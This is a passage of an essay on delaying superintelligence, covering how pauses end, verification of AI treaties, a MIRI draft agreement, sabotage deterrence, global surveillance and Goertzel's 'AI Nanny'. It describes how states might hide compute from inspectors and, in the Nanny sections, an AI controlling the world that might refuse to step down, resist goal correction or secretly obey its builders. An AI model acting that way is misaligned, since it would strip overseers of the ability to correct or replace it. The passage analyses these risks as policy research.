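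Paused work usually resumed when people had a strong interest in resuming it. Geneticists wanted to continue their research, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes commercial hopes for the new technique as well as safety fears. When the government lifted the 2014 pause, some virologists were relieved and planned to restart their experiments, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. By contrast, few people stood to gain much from Antarctic mining or human cloning. On this evidence, a pause in AI is more likely to end too early than to become permanent, because so much money and military power would depend on ending it. But German electricity companies failed to keep their reactors, even though they also had a great deal to gain from keeping them.

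A delay also seems more likely to end if somebody has a duty to decide whether it should. The scientists at Asilomar met to settle whether work should resume, and the government had promised to declare an end to the 2014 pause, while the whaling commission only had to consider a change.

None of these activities could have made one country richer than all other countries combined, and none was rapidly getting cheaper while also helping to improve itself. Nor would ending any of the delays have meant a launch that might kill everyone if it failed. We can use these cases to find ways a delay can go wrong, but not to estimate how often an AI pause would become permanent.

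### Writing an ending into the law

If a ban expires unless legislators renew it, it can't become permanent just because they neglect to repeal it. But they may renew it out of habit, as the yearly clause on edited embryos suggests. Governments may also keep observing a ban after it expires for fear of being the first to stop, as they did with the nuclear test moratorium. An expiry date can also end a useful ban too soon. In Binder's example, the best delay was 29 years. A five-year ban would need five renewals to last that long, and if each has a 90 per cent chance of passing, there is a 41 per cent chance that the ban ends early.

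Requiring a supermajority to renew a delay makes a permanent ban less likely, but lets a minority end the delay. If renewal takes two-thirds of the votes, a little over a third can block it. The whaling rule instead lets a minority keep the ban. If a treaty requires every member to agree, a single government can end the ban when the vote is on renewing it, or keep it forever when the vote is on lifting it.

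Legislators could make the ban harder to renew over time. A simple majority could renew it for the first 30 years, while an early launch was the greater danger, and renewal could require a two-thirds majority after that. This wouldn't fully bind later legislators, who could change the rule by a simple majority if it were an ordinary law.

A scheduled review is easier to agree on because it doesn't threaten either side. For the same reason, it may achieve nothing, since the ban continues if the review ends in deadlock. Reviews also miss their deadlines. The 2014 deliberations and the 2025 policy each took more than three times as long as planned.

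Requiring a body to rule on the exit condition by a set date gives stronger protection against a permanent delay, provided the law also specifies what happens if the body misses the deadline. If the launch could cause extinction, the ban should probably continue after a missed deadline and the decision should pass to an elected body, so that officials can't extend the ban by not ruling.

The body could still refuse every time, like Bostrom's swimmer. One safeguard is to require it to state publicly, with each refusal, what evidence would change its decision. If researchers produced that evidence and the body refused again, it would have to give a new justification. Bostrom warns that sensible safety criteria may be hard to state precisely, so the body would need some freedom to revise them. But it would have to explain each revision publicly, so that others could more easily tell whether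 it was responding to new dangers or just postponing the decision.

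## What must be verified and enforced

Anyone deciding whether to end a ban needs to know whether everyone has complied with it. Governments also want a way to check compliance before they stop AI development, because a government that stops while its rival continues in secret falls behind. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal ways to check were not yet technically feasible, but argued that physical access, such as visits to data centres, could often replace them.

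Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks:

- The models that a developer declares really came from the training it declares.
- Those models pass the required tests.
- The known data centres did nothing else.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

The checks are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A treaty that also limits small experiments or research needs other methods.

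### Chips and factories

Inspection would be easiest at the start of the supply chain, because very few companies can make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track each one to a registered data centre.

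The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and x-ray some of those vehicles.

No such system exists for AI chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power. China is also building its own chip industry, whose factories foreign inspectors can't enter. Counting every new chip as it leaves the factory would still miss those sold before the counting began.

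### Data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines this requires, as well as the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

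A government could hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power. Inspectors would then have to visit the smelters, where they would recognise racks of servers at once. For smaller clusters, they would depend on sales records, compulsory registration and informers. All of these tools exist, but no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a data centre. Evasion is hardest to catch when a government sabotages its own search, for example by leaving a military site off the register.

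### Training runs

Inside a data centre, chips that are training a new model look the same as chips that are running an old one. Inspectors have several ways to tell the difference:

- They can limit the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables allow one and prevent the other.
- They can check the operator's accounts. The operator declares every job, and inspectors rerun a sample on computers they trust. They also estimate the total work done from the power used, and see whether the declared jobs add up to it.
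- They can attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- They can use security features built into the chips, which would keep a record of what each chip did.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. If inspectors could measure the work of 100,000 H100s only to within 5 per cent, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. At the training speeds Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations to train its V3 model. To make a run of that size take a year on hidden chips, inspectors would need to measure the work to within about 0.03 per cent. A prohibited run hidden among legal work is therefore the evasion this method is most likely to miss, and inspectors would want to combine the method with others.

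Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The three technical layers are chip features, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The three human layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a fully developed version of any layer could verify compliance by itself. Only the human layers currently need little preparation, and nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. The technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

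Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that it will be two to five years before chip features could resist a state that is trying to cheat but is afraid of getting caught. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or the chips would have to be off. Current verification is mostly self-reporting. In the European Union, for instance, developers must notify the authorities about general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developers calculate the figure themselves.

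### Research

Research is the hardest activity to inspect because it can leave few physical traces, so Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the people who do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and governments could make AI researchers a similar offer.

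Banned research might also show up in permitted training runs. If developers may use only methods on an approved list, an unfamiliar method in a run is evidence that somebody has been doing banned research.

None of this exists yet for AI. The evasion most likely to succeed is for a handful of researchers to look for a different kind of AI using ordinary computers. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI activities from dangerous ones.

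Tracking people also becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covered only how to detect unauthorised development. It left unauthorised use, such as AI systems doing dangerous AI research, for future work, a gap that matters more now than it did then.

### A draft treaty from start to finish

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft treaty when few existed. The most detailed successor is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published in November 2025. It contains rules, commentary and precedents for 15 articles. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

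A council of the United States and China would govern the agreement and could admit other members. Each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run inspections and propose changes to the limits.

The draft sets these limits on training:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do this much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code and data for review first. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve the run in writing.
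- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ is illegal. Many of these models are freely available, so nobody can recall them, but inspectors can try to stop people from greatly improving them.

Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The council could also cap the number of new chips made each year, which would limit the overhang.

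A delay would restrict research on better general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered computers and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

If a member suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. A country that broke the rules could face sanctions or lose its chips. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. The same would apply to countries that never joined. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or destroying its AI chips and the machines for making them.

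Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, including an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years, and a single project under global supervision. But the articles contain none of these conditions. As drafted, the agreement delays superintelligence indefinitely, with a review every three years and terms that the council can amend.

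### Objections to the draft

One of the main complaints is that the ban has no exit plan. Defenders answer that the council can change the rules later. But the council needs consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place forever.

The same veto could also weaken the ban over time. If training methods improve, the limits must be lowered to keep the ban effective. The head of the technical body can lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If two governments couldn't agree on any changes, the ban would formally be permanent but would become steadily easier to evade.

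Challenge inspections have a similar weakness. They need consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, which don't need the other side's consent to operate but have no right to demand access to a building.

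Another objection is that the draft leaves too many chips in existence. A government that seized 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁷ in about four months. If all the chips and factories were gone, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give other countries time to intervene. The MIRI team considered this objection but chose to keep the chips, because running existing models is valuable and they think inspectors could monitor the chips.

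Critics also fear that so much control over computers and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to people who think it is far away, because they would be accepting the controls now to avoid a distant danger.

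The draft focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption has weakened since 2025. The share of Anthropic's research that AI systems already do suggests that AI is close to substantially automating its own development, if it isn't doing so already. The paper says that once this happens, a treaty also has to control what existing models do, which requires more invasive monitoring. A ban that began now might need inspectors to read some of what AI systems were working on, and nobody knows how hard that would be.

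### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to hold back superintelligence without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, so states that expect this have little reason to try. The rivals might begin by secretly disrupting training runs, then attack power supplies and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres.

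Threatening sabotage is attractive because nobody has to sign an agreement or let inspectors in, but the threat works only if rivals can tell when a project is getting dangerous. An intelligence explosion might happen in existing data centres, through research that satellites can't see. Rivals who are unsure may attack too late, or attack a harmless project. An attack also destroys equipment but not knowledge, so it delays the project only until the target rebuilds.

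Sabotage could start a war, and that possibility raises the background risk. In Binder's example, the best delay was 29 years, with a 96 per cent chance of success. If repeated threats of sabotage raise the yearly background risk from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the best delay drops to about 19 years and the chance of success to 92 per cent. That is still much better than launching immediately. But the threat would have to work for 19 years, and there is no condition for ending the delay. The standoff ends when one side believes it can win or can survive an attack.

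*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI publication, includes among its research questions how likely such a standoff is and how to make it more stable. One way is to add inspections, so that governments attack only on good evidence. With inspections, the arrangement looks much like the draft treaty, which also ultimately relies on the threat of military force. Sanctions might stop a small country, but if the United States or China openly broke the agreement, the other would have little besides military force to threaten it with.

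### Why a long ban needs more than a short one

Suppose a ban allows training runs of up to 10²⁴ operations, and a dangerous system needs 1,000 times as much. Researchers keep finding better methods, which divide the amount needed by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the dangerous system needs 1,000/*g*ᵗ times the permitted amount. When that falls to 1, anyone can build the system legally. The ban therefore holds for

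ln(1,000) / ln(g) years.

This is about 6.3 years if *g* is 3, 3.9 years if it is 6, and 2.5 years if it is 16. Estimates of the rate start at around 3. During a six-month pause, a rate of 3 would reduce the amount needed by only about 40 per cent, so the drafters could ignore it, but a ban lasting decades has to deal with it.

One solution is to keep lowering the limits. At a *g* of 3, every limit has to fall by two-thirds each year. The draft's limit of 16 unregistered H100s would fall to one chip after two and a half years. After six years, it would be below the computing power of many gaming computers, so inspectors would have to monitor people's homes.

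The other solution is to slow the research. For a ban with a fixed limit to last 30 years, *g* can't be higher than about 1.26, and for it to last a century, about 1.07. One breakthrough could shorten the ban by years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, a figure Scher and colleagues cite. A discovery of that size would take about eight and a half years off a 30-year ban.

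The two solutions work better together. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten extends the ban by two years if *g* is 3, but by ten years if *g* is 1.26.

Better methods also make small hidden clusters more dangerous. The next table shows how long a secret project would need to train the dangerous system if training it takes 10²⁷ operations today and *g* is 3.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Training time today | After 3 years | After 6 years |
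|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very high | 4 months | 4 days | 4 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 3 years | 6 weeks | 2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 32 years | 14 months | 16 days |
| 100 | Low | 320 years | 12 years | 5 months |

At first, inspectors could miss 1,000 chips without much danger, but six years later, missing 100 could be enough to make the ban fail. These figures are based on the training speeds in the MIRI paper and count only the final training run. A real project would also need time for experiments, but it might save time by improving an existing model.

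The calculation would be too optimistic if models could become dangerous without more training, for example by running longer on each problem. Lowering a compute threshold would not prevent this.

### Four delays compared

| Delay | What inspectors monitor | Who must join | What breaks it | What a safe ending needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of months | Large data centres and training runs | The leading companies, and China if the pause outlasts the American lead | A hidden run, or a rival that catches up | Limits that rise in steps, with tests at each step |
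| Conditional delay | The same, plus test results and, if it lasts, chips and research | Every country that could catch up before the condition is met | Manipulated tests, or better methods | An exit condition and an independent judge |
| Ban of decades | Chip factories, small clusters, research and the use of existing models | Almost every country | Cheap training methods, withdrawal, or a new government | Safety research, trained staff and a gradual release of chips |
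| Permanent ban | All of these, and eventually ordinary computers and other routes to AI | Every country, for all time | One successful violation | Nothing if it holds, but a procedure in case later generations repeal it |

A pause of months could begin with methods that already exist. Companies have given outsiders access, as Anthropic did with METR, and a team like that could probably notice if a large training run continued. It would have more trouble noticing continued research. Anthropic's redactions also show that companies will want to keep some evidence private.

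The number of countries a delay has to include depends on how quickly the others could catch up. The American lead over China is a matter of months, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the two countries together might have a couple of years before another country reached their level. A longer delay has to include those other countries or keep AI chips away from them.

A conditional delay is the hardest to plan for, because nobody knows how long it will last. If the condition is met in two years, governments may need only to watch large data centres. If it takes 30 years, they will need almost everything in the row below. Governments could start by watching data centres and add research limits later, but by then researchers might have published the methods the limits were supposed to prevent. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which relies on audits above a compute threshold, would face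 this problem if a pause under it lasted for years.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. China's foreign ministry gave a similar account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom noted that the White House set no date for opening the channel. The White House also didn't specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

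Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the channel can work, both governments would have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the summit's results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

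US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Shared testing methods could one day help settle whether an exit condition has been met, but exchanging them wouldn't by itself let either country check the other's results.

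At home, the US government has left verification mostly to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, with Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control:

- Monitoring of its models during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works.
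- An external auditor.
- An independent committee of the board.

The accord is voluntary, and it doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text allows for its measures to become law later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, which puts the deadline at the start of February 2027.

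None of these measures delays anything. The accord comes closest to what a short pause would need, because external auditors could check whether a company had stopped training. But it doesn't require any company to stop, and it doesn't cover Chinese developers.

The MIRI draft includes a plan for reaching a treaty in stages, which gives some idea of how much remains to be done. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips and developing verification methods. In the second, they would open secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their data centres and most important AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits, and in the fourth, the treaty would take effect.

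The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the published terms include neither the reports nor the advance notice. Advance notice would be a modest step, since it wouldn't stop any training, but it would let each government compare what its rival declared with what its own satellites and spies could see. Both would get some practice at verification before they had to rely on it.

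## Enforcement over generations: surveillance, world government and the AI Nanny

A ban on superintelligence is easiest to enforce while dangerous training runs need thousands of chips. As methods improve, the legal limits on training compute have to be lowered, and inspectors may eventually have to watch small groups and home computers. Matthew Barnett argues that a ban lasting that long would probably need a global police state. Ben Goertzel also doubted that people could hold back dangerous technology by ordinary means, and proposed having an AI do it instead.

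### From cheap training to a police state

Barnett's argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* has four steps:

1. Training becomes cheap. Going by one estimate of how much computation the human brain does, developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations. In 2023, that much computation cost about $1 million.
2. Countries then have a strong reason to cheat, because the AI could make them very rich. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens, which gain far less than a country with advanced AI would.
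3. Only something like a world government could stop the cheating. Creating one might mean going to war with countries that refused to join.
4. The world government would have to halt progress in both chips and training methods. Much of the progress in methods comes from small experiments and published papers, so the authorities would have to monitor researchers everywhere and suppress what people normally regard as free speech.

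Barnett admits his conclusion is uncertain. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak.

The claim about cheap training rests on two trends. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and Barnett cites an estimate that better methods halve the computation needed in computer vision every nine months. If both trends continued, a $1 million training run would cost $1,000 about six years later. Even if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, falling prices could cancel the increase within a decade.

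But a ban could also interrupt these trends. Chips get cheaper because companies keep building better factories, and there are few factories to control. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) put the number of chip factories worldwide at around 200. If governments stopped all production of AI chips, and a tenth of the existing ones wore out each year (an invented figure), about 4 per cent would be left after 30 years. Turchin and colleagues warn that closing factories would have serious economic costs, and that the world may already have enough computers, including graphics cards, to build dangerous AI.

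Methods are harder to control than factories, but Barnett's figure of 10²⁴ operations assumes a lot of progress in methods. DeepSeek's V3 took more operations than that to train and still fell well short of human-level AI. Somebody would have to find better methods without large experiments, public funding or open publication, and nobody knows how much these limits would slow them down.

Nuclear weapons show that states can limit a dangerous technology for decades without a world government. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that only nine states have them, more than 70 years after Hiroshima, and that probably no private group ever has. He partly credits treaties, but a bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the late 1970s, an American magazine published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal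 challenge from the government, and no terrorist group has built one since. Scarce chips could limit AI in the same way for as long as dangerous systems need large numbers of them.

The comparison with tax havens also leaves out that a country that launches a dangerous superintelligence puts its own people at risk too, while a tax haven gets rich at other countries' expense. Cheating mainly attracts governments that think the launch risk is low or, like Binder's threatened government, are more afraid of waiting. Stigma might discourage some of the rest. Turchin and colleagues give the example of landmines. Even some countries outside the treaty made fewer of them once the weapons had become shameful.

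All of these controls get weaker as more people become able to build a dangerous system. If ten groups could build one, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that at least one did. With 1,000 groups, the chance would be 63 per cent. Barnett's argument is therefore convincing when applied to a ban that has to last for centuries, unless protective technology keeps up, as Futerman hopes. It is much less convincing when applied to a ban of 20 or 30 years that begins while chips are scarce.

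### What total surveillance would involve

Barnett takes his picture of a police state from Bostrom, whose argument is about technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

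- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- States can't reliably cooperate on global problems when their own security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance.

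As long as only a few companies and governments can build superintelligence, the main danger is a race, in which the leader has to choose between launching too early and losing to someone less careful. Agreements between states could prevent that. If training became cheap, the situation would be more like Bostrom's "easy nukes", an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Cheap superintelligence might even be worse in one respect, because few people want to blow up a city, but many might launch a dangerous AI that they wrongly believed was safe.

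To deal with easy nukes, a state would have to stop people before they acted. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, supplying everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

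The tags would probably not work well against secret AI research. A training run on a few computers might take weeks, which would give the police time to act, but it would look much like ordinary programming. Suppose one person in a million tries to build a dangerous AI each year, and the tags wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand. In a world of eight billion people, even if the tags missed no offenders, officers would have to investigate about eight million innocent people to catch 8,000 offenders.

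An AI ban would also have less public support than a ban on blowing up cities. Bostrom's argument supports policing acts that a very large majority, which he puts at more than 99 per cent, strongly opposes. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent of Americans supported a conditional ban. The police would have to use the tags against many people who thought the law was wrong, and Bostrom's argument doesn't support that.

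Bostrom doesn't say whether such surveillance would be desirable overall. He warns that even an unused system would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. But the system would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. A system built carefully in calm times might also prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

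Legal safeguards would only partly protect against abuse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites research by Steven Feldstein, who found AI surveillance in every major region, including advanced democracies. He also found that even democracies with a strong rule of law often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

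Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny in a magazine article in 2011 and published a journal version in 2012. He disliked the idea but compared it to government, which he also considered odious and necessary.

The Nanny would be perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems that cover the internet and the physical world. It would also control huge numbers of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. Its programmers would give it an explicit list of goals:

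- Don't change these goals.
- Don't increase your own intelligence rapidly.
- Cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten your ability to achieve your other goals.
- Don't do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
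- Be open to thoughtful people who suggest that you have misunderstood your goals.

The argument for building it has five premises:

1. Nobody can in practice halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good singularity.
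5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel considers the first four premises likely but not certain, and the fifth a value judgement. The premises leave out how dangerous the Nanny itself would be, and Binder's example with a launch risk of 20 per cent shows why that matters. If a working Nanny removes every other risk, then after 200 years, when launch risk is practically zero, the only danger left is the Nanny.

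If nobody can enforce an ordinary ban, the alternative to the Nanny is to launch now with an 80 per cent chance of success, so the Nanny is worth building if its chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent. But if governments can enforce a ban for 29 years, the chance of success without a Nanny is 96 per cent, and the Nanny's risk would have to be below about 4 per cent. It may not be that safe, because a machine as far above humans as humans are above apes would itself be a superintelligence, and creating it might be the launch that supporters of delay want to postpone.

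### One machine, three kinds of delay

The Nanny's goal of ceding control determines which kind of delay it enforces. Goertzel's 200-year limit makes the delay timed. Programmers could instead make it conditional by having the Nanny step down once a successor passed a stated test, or permanent by leaving out the handover. The rest of the machine would stay the same, so anyone who builds a temporary Nanny has also built nearly all of a permanent one.

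Goertzel considers what would happen if researchers learned how to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years. People would have to wait another 180, but he sees no great loss, because the Nanny would keep them alive and comfortable. This answer depends on the Nanny abolishing involuntary death, which would leave existing people little reason to hurry. Otherwise, about 11 billion people would die during those 180 years at current rates. The wait also seems unnecessary, since a mandate to hand over "within" 200 years allows the Nanny to do so earlier.

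If nobody has solved the problem after 200 years, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. Repeated renewals could make the delay indefinite, as with an ordinary ban. But the goal he wrote doesn't allow for renewal, because it requires the Nanny to cede control to a more intelligent AI by the deadline, whether or not anyone knows how to make that AI safe. Somebody would have to change the goal before then, and the Nanny has a strong inhibition against changing its goals.

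### Can anyone build a safe Nanny?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the best-known objection to the AI Nanny. As Turchin and colleagues report it, making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. If so, the Nanny would save little time, because people who could build a safe one would nearly be able to build a safe superintelligence.

Goertzel had already answered a stronger claim, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that kept its good goals. He replied that keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement is especially hard, and that the Nanny avoids this problem by hardly changing itself. This is a real difference, but the Nanny's makers would still have to give it goals that matched their intentions and make sure it wasn't just behaving well during tests.

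His answer has also weakened since 2011. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that programmers could write, and conceded that a Nanny might be harder to build if its designers didn't understand its inner workings well. Today's leading models learn their behaviour in training and contain no list of goals that a programmer can edit.

Mistakes in the AI Nanny's goals might be permanent. Goertzel imagines a critic who asks what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny took over, and his whole answer is "Oops." He says more about the risk of the Nanny misinterpreting its goals. Its goal of being open to criticism should help, though he admits that it might misinterpret that goal too, and he wants people to gain experience with the Nanny before they give it much power. But the inhibition that keeps the Nanny from drifting away from its goals also keeps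 people from correcting them. Letting people change the goals by vote would allow anyone who could rig the vote to take over the Nanny.

The builders might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replies that fear of being captured and tortured for the password by suspicious rivals would give them a reason not to. This is a weak deterrent, because builders who controlled the Nanny would have its robots to protect them. Goertzel also suggests an open, international and democratic project, which is better because outsiders could look for hidden controls. However, it would also show everyone else how to build powerful AI before there was a Nanny to stop them.

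Goertzel expects the Nanny to step down at the end of its term. He argues that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine with fixed goals has no reason to become selfish. Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power, but Goertzel replies that this applies mainly to systems that compete with equals. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Omohundro's argument more broadly, saying that extra resources help with almost any goal and that a system that protects itself is more likely to achieve its goals.

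The Nanny could therefore refuse to step down even if it isn't selfish. One of its goals is to prevent technologies that threaten its other goals, and a more intelligent AI is the clearest example. Blocking all research on such AI would leave the Nanny without a successor after 200 years, but allowing it would mean tolerating work on the most dangerous technology. Its makers would have to decide which goal takes priority, and they might get only one attempt.

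Even a safe Nanny would need power over the whole world to enforce anything. Goertzel sees two ways to get it. One party could install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the leading governments could cooperate far more closely than they do today. Turchin and colleagues warn that rivals might attack first if they learned that someone was building an AI to take control. They think such close cooperation might require a world government, which was Barnett's original worry.

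### Enforcement by many AIs, or by several institutions

Turchin and colleagues call the Nanny a global solution because it deals with every AI on Earth, not just one system. They sort global solutions into four groups by how many advanced AIs would exist, but only some of these would postpone superintelligence.

| Group | What prevents a dangerous AI | Would it postpone superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
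| No AI | Bans, or control of scarce inputs such as chip factories | Yes, while enforcement lasts |
| One AI | The first powerful AI stops all others, as the Nanny would | Only if that AI isn't already a superintelligence |
| Net of AIs | Many AIs watch and restrain one another | Only if all of them stay limited |
| Humans inside AI | People become part of the AI, for example as uploaded minds | No, since this is a way of building it |

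Turchin and colleagues reject the first group because they think a ban would be unethical, given the lost benefits, and ineffective, given the pressure to build AI. The ethical objection won't persuade anyone who thinks a launch would probably kill everybody. They also wrote in 2019 that few people argued for a global ban, which is no longer true.

They also describe weaker versions of the Nanny. The simplest is a worldwide surveillance network that has little intelligence and enforces a ban on self-improving AI. A more capable version relies on a huge store of knowledge instead of general intelligence, and another consists of many narrow systems that act as AI police. These versions suit a delay better than Goertzel's because people could build them without first creating a superintelligence. But they would be worse at catching clever people evading the ban, which matters more as training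 gets cheaper.

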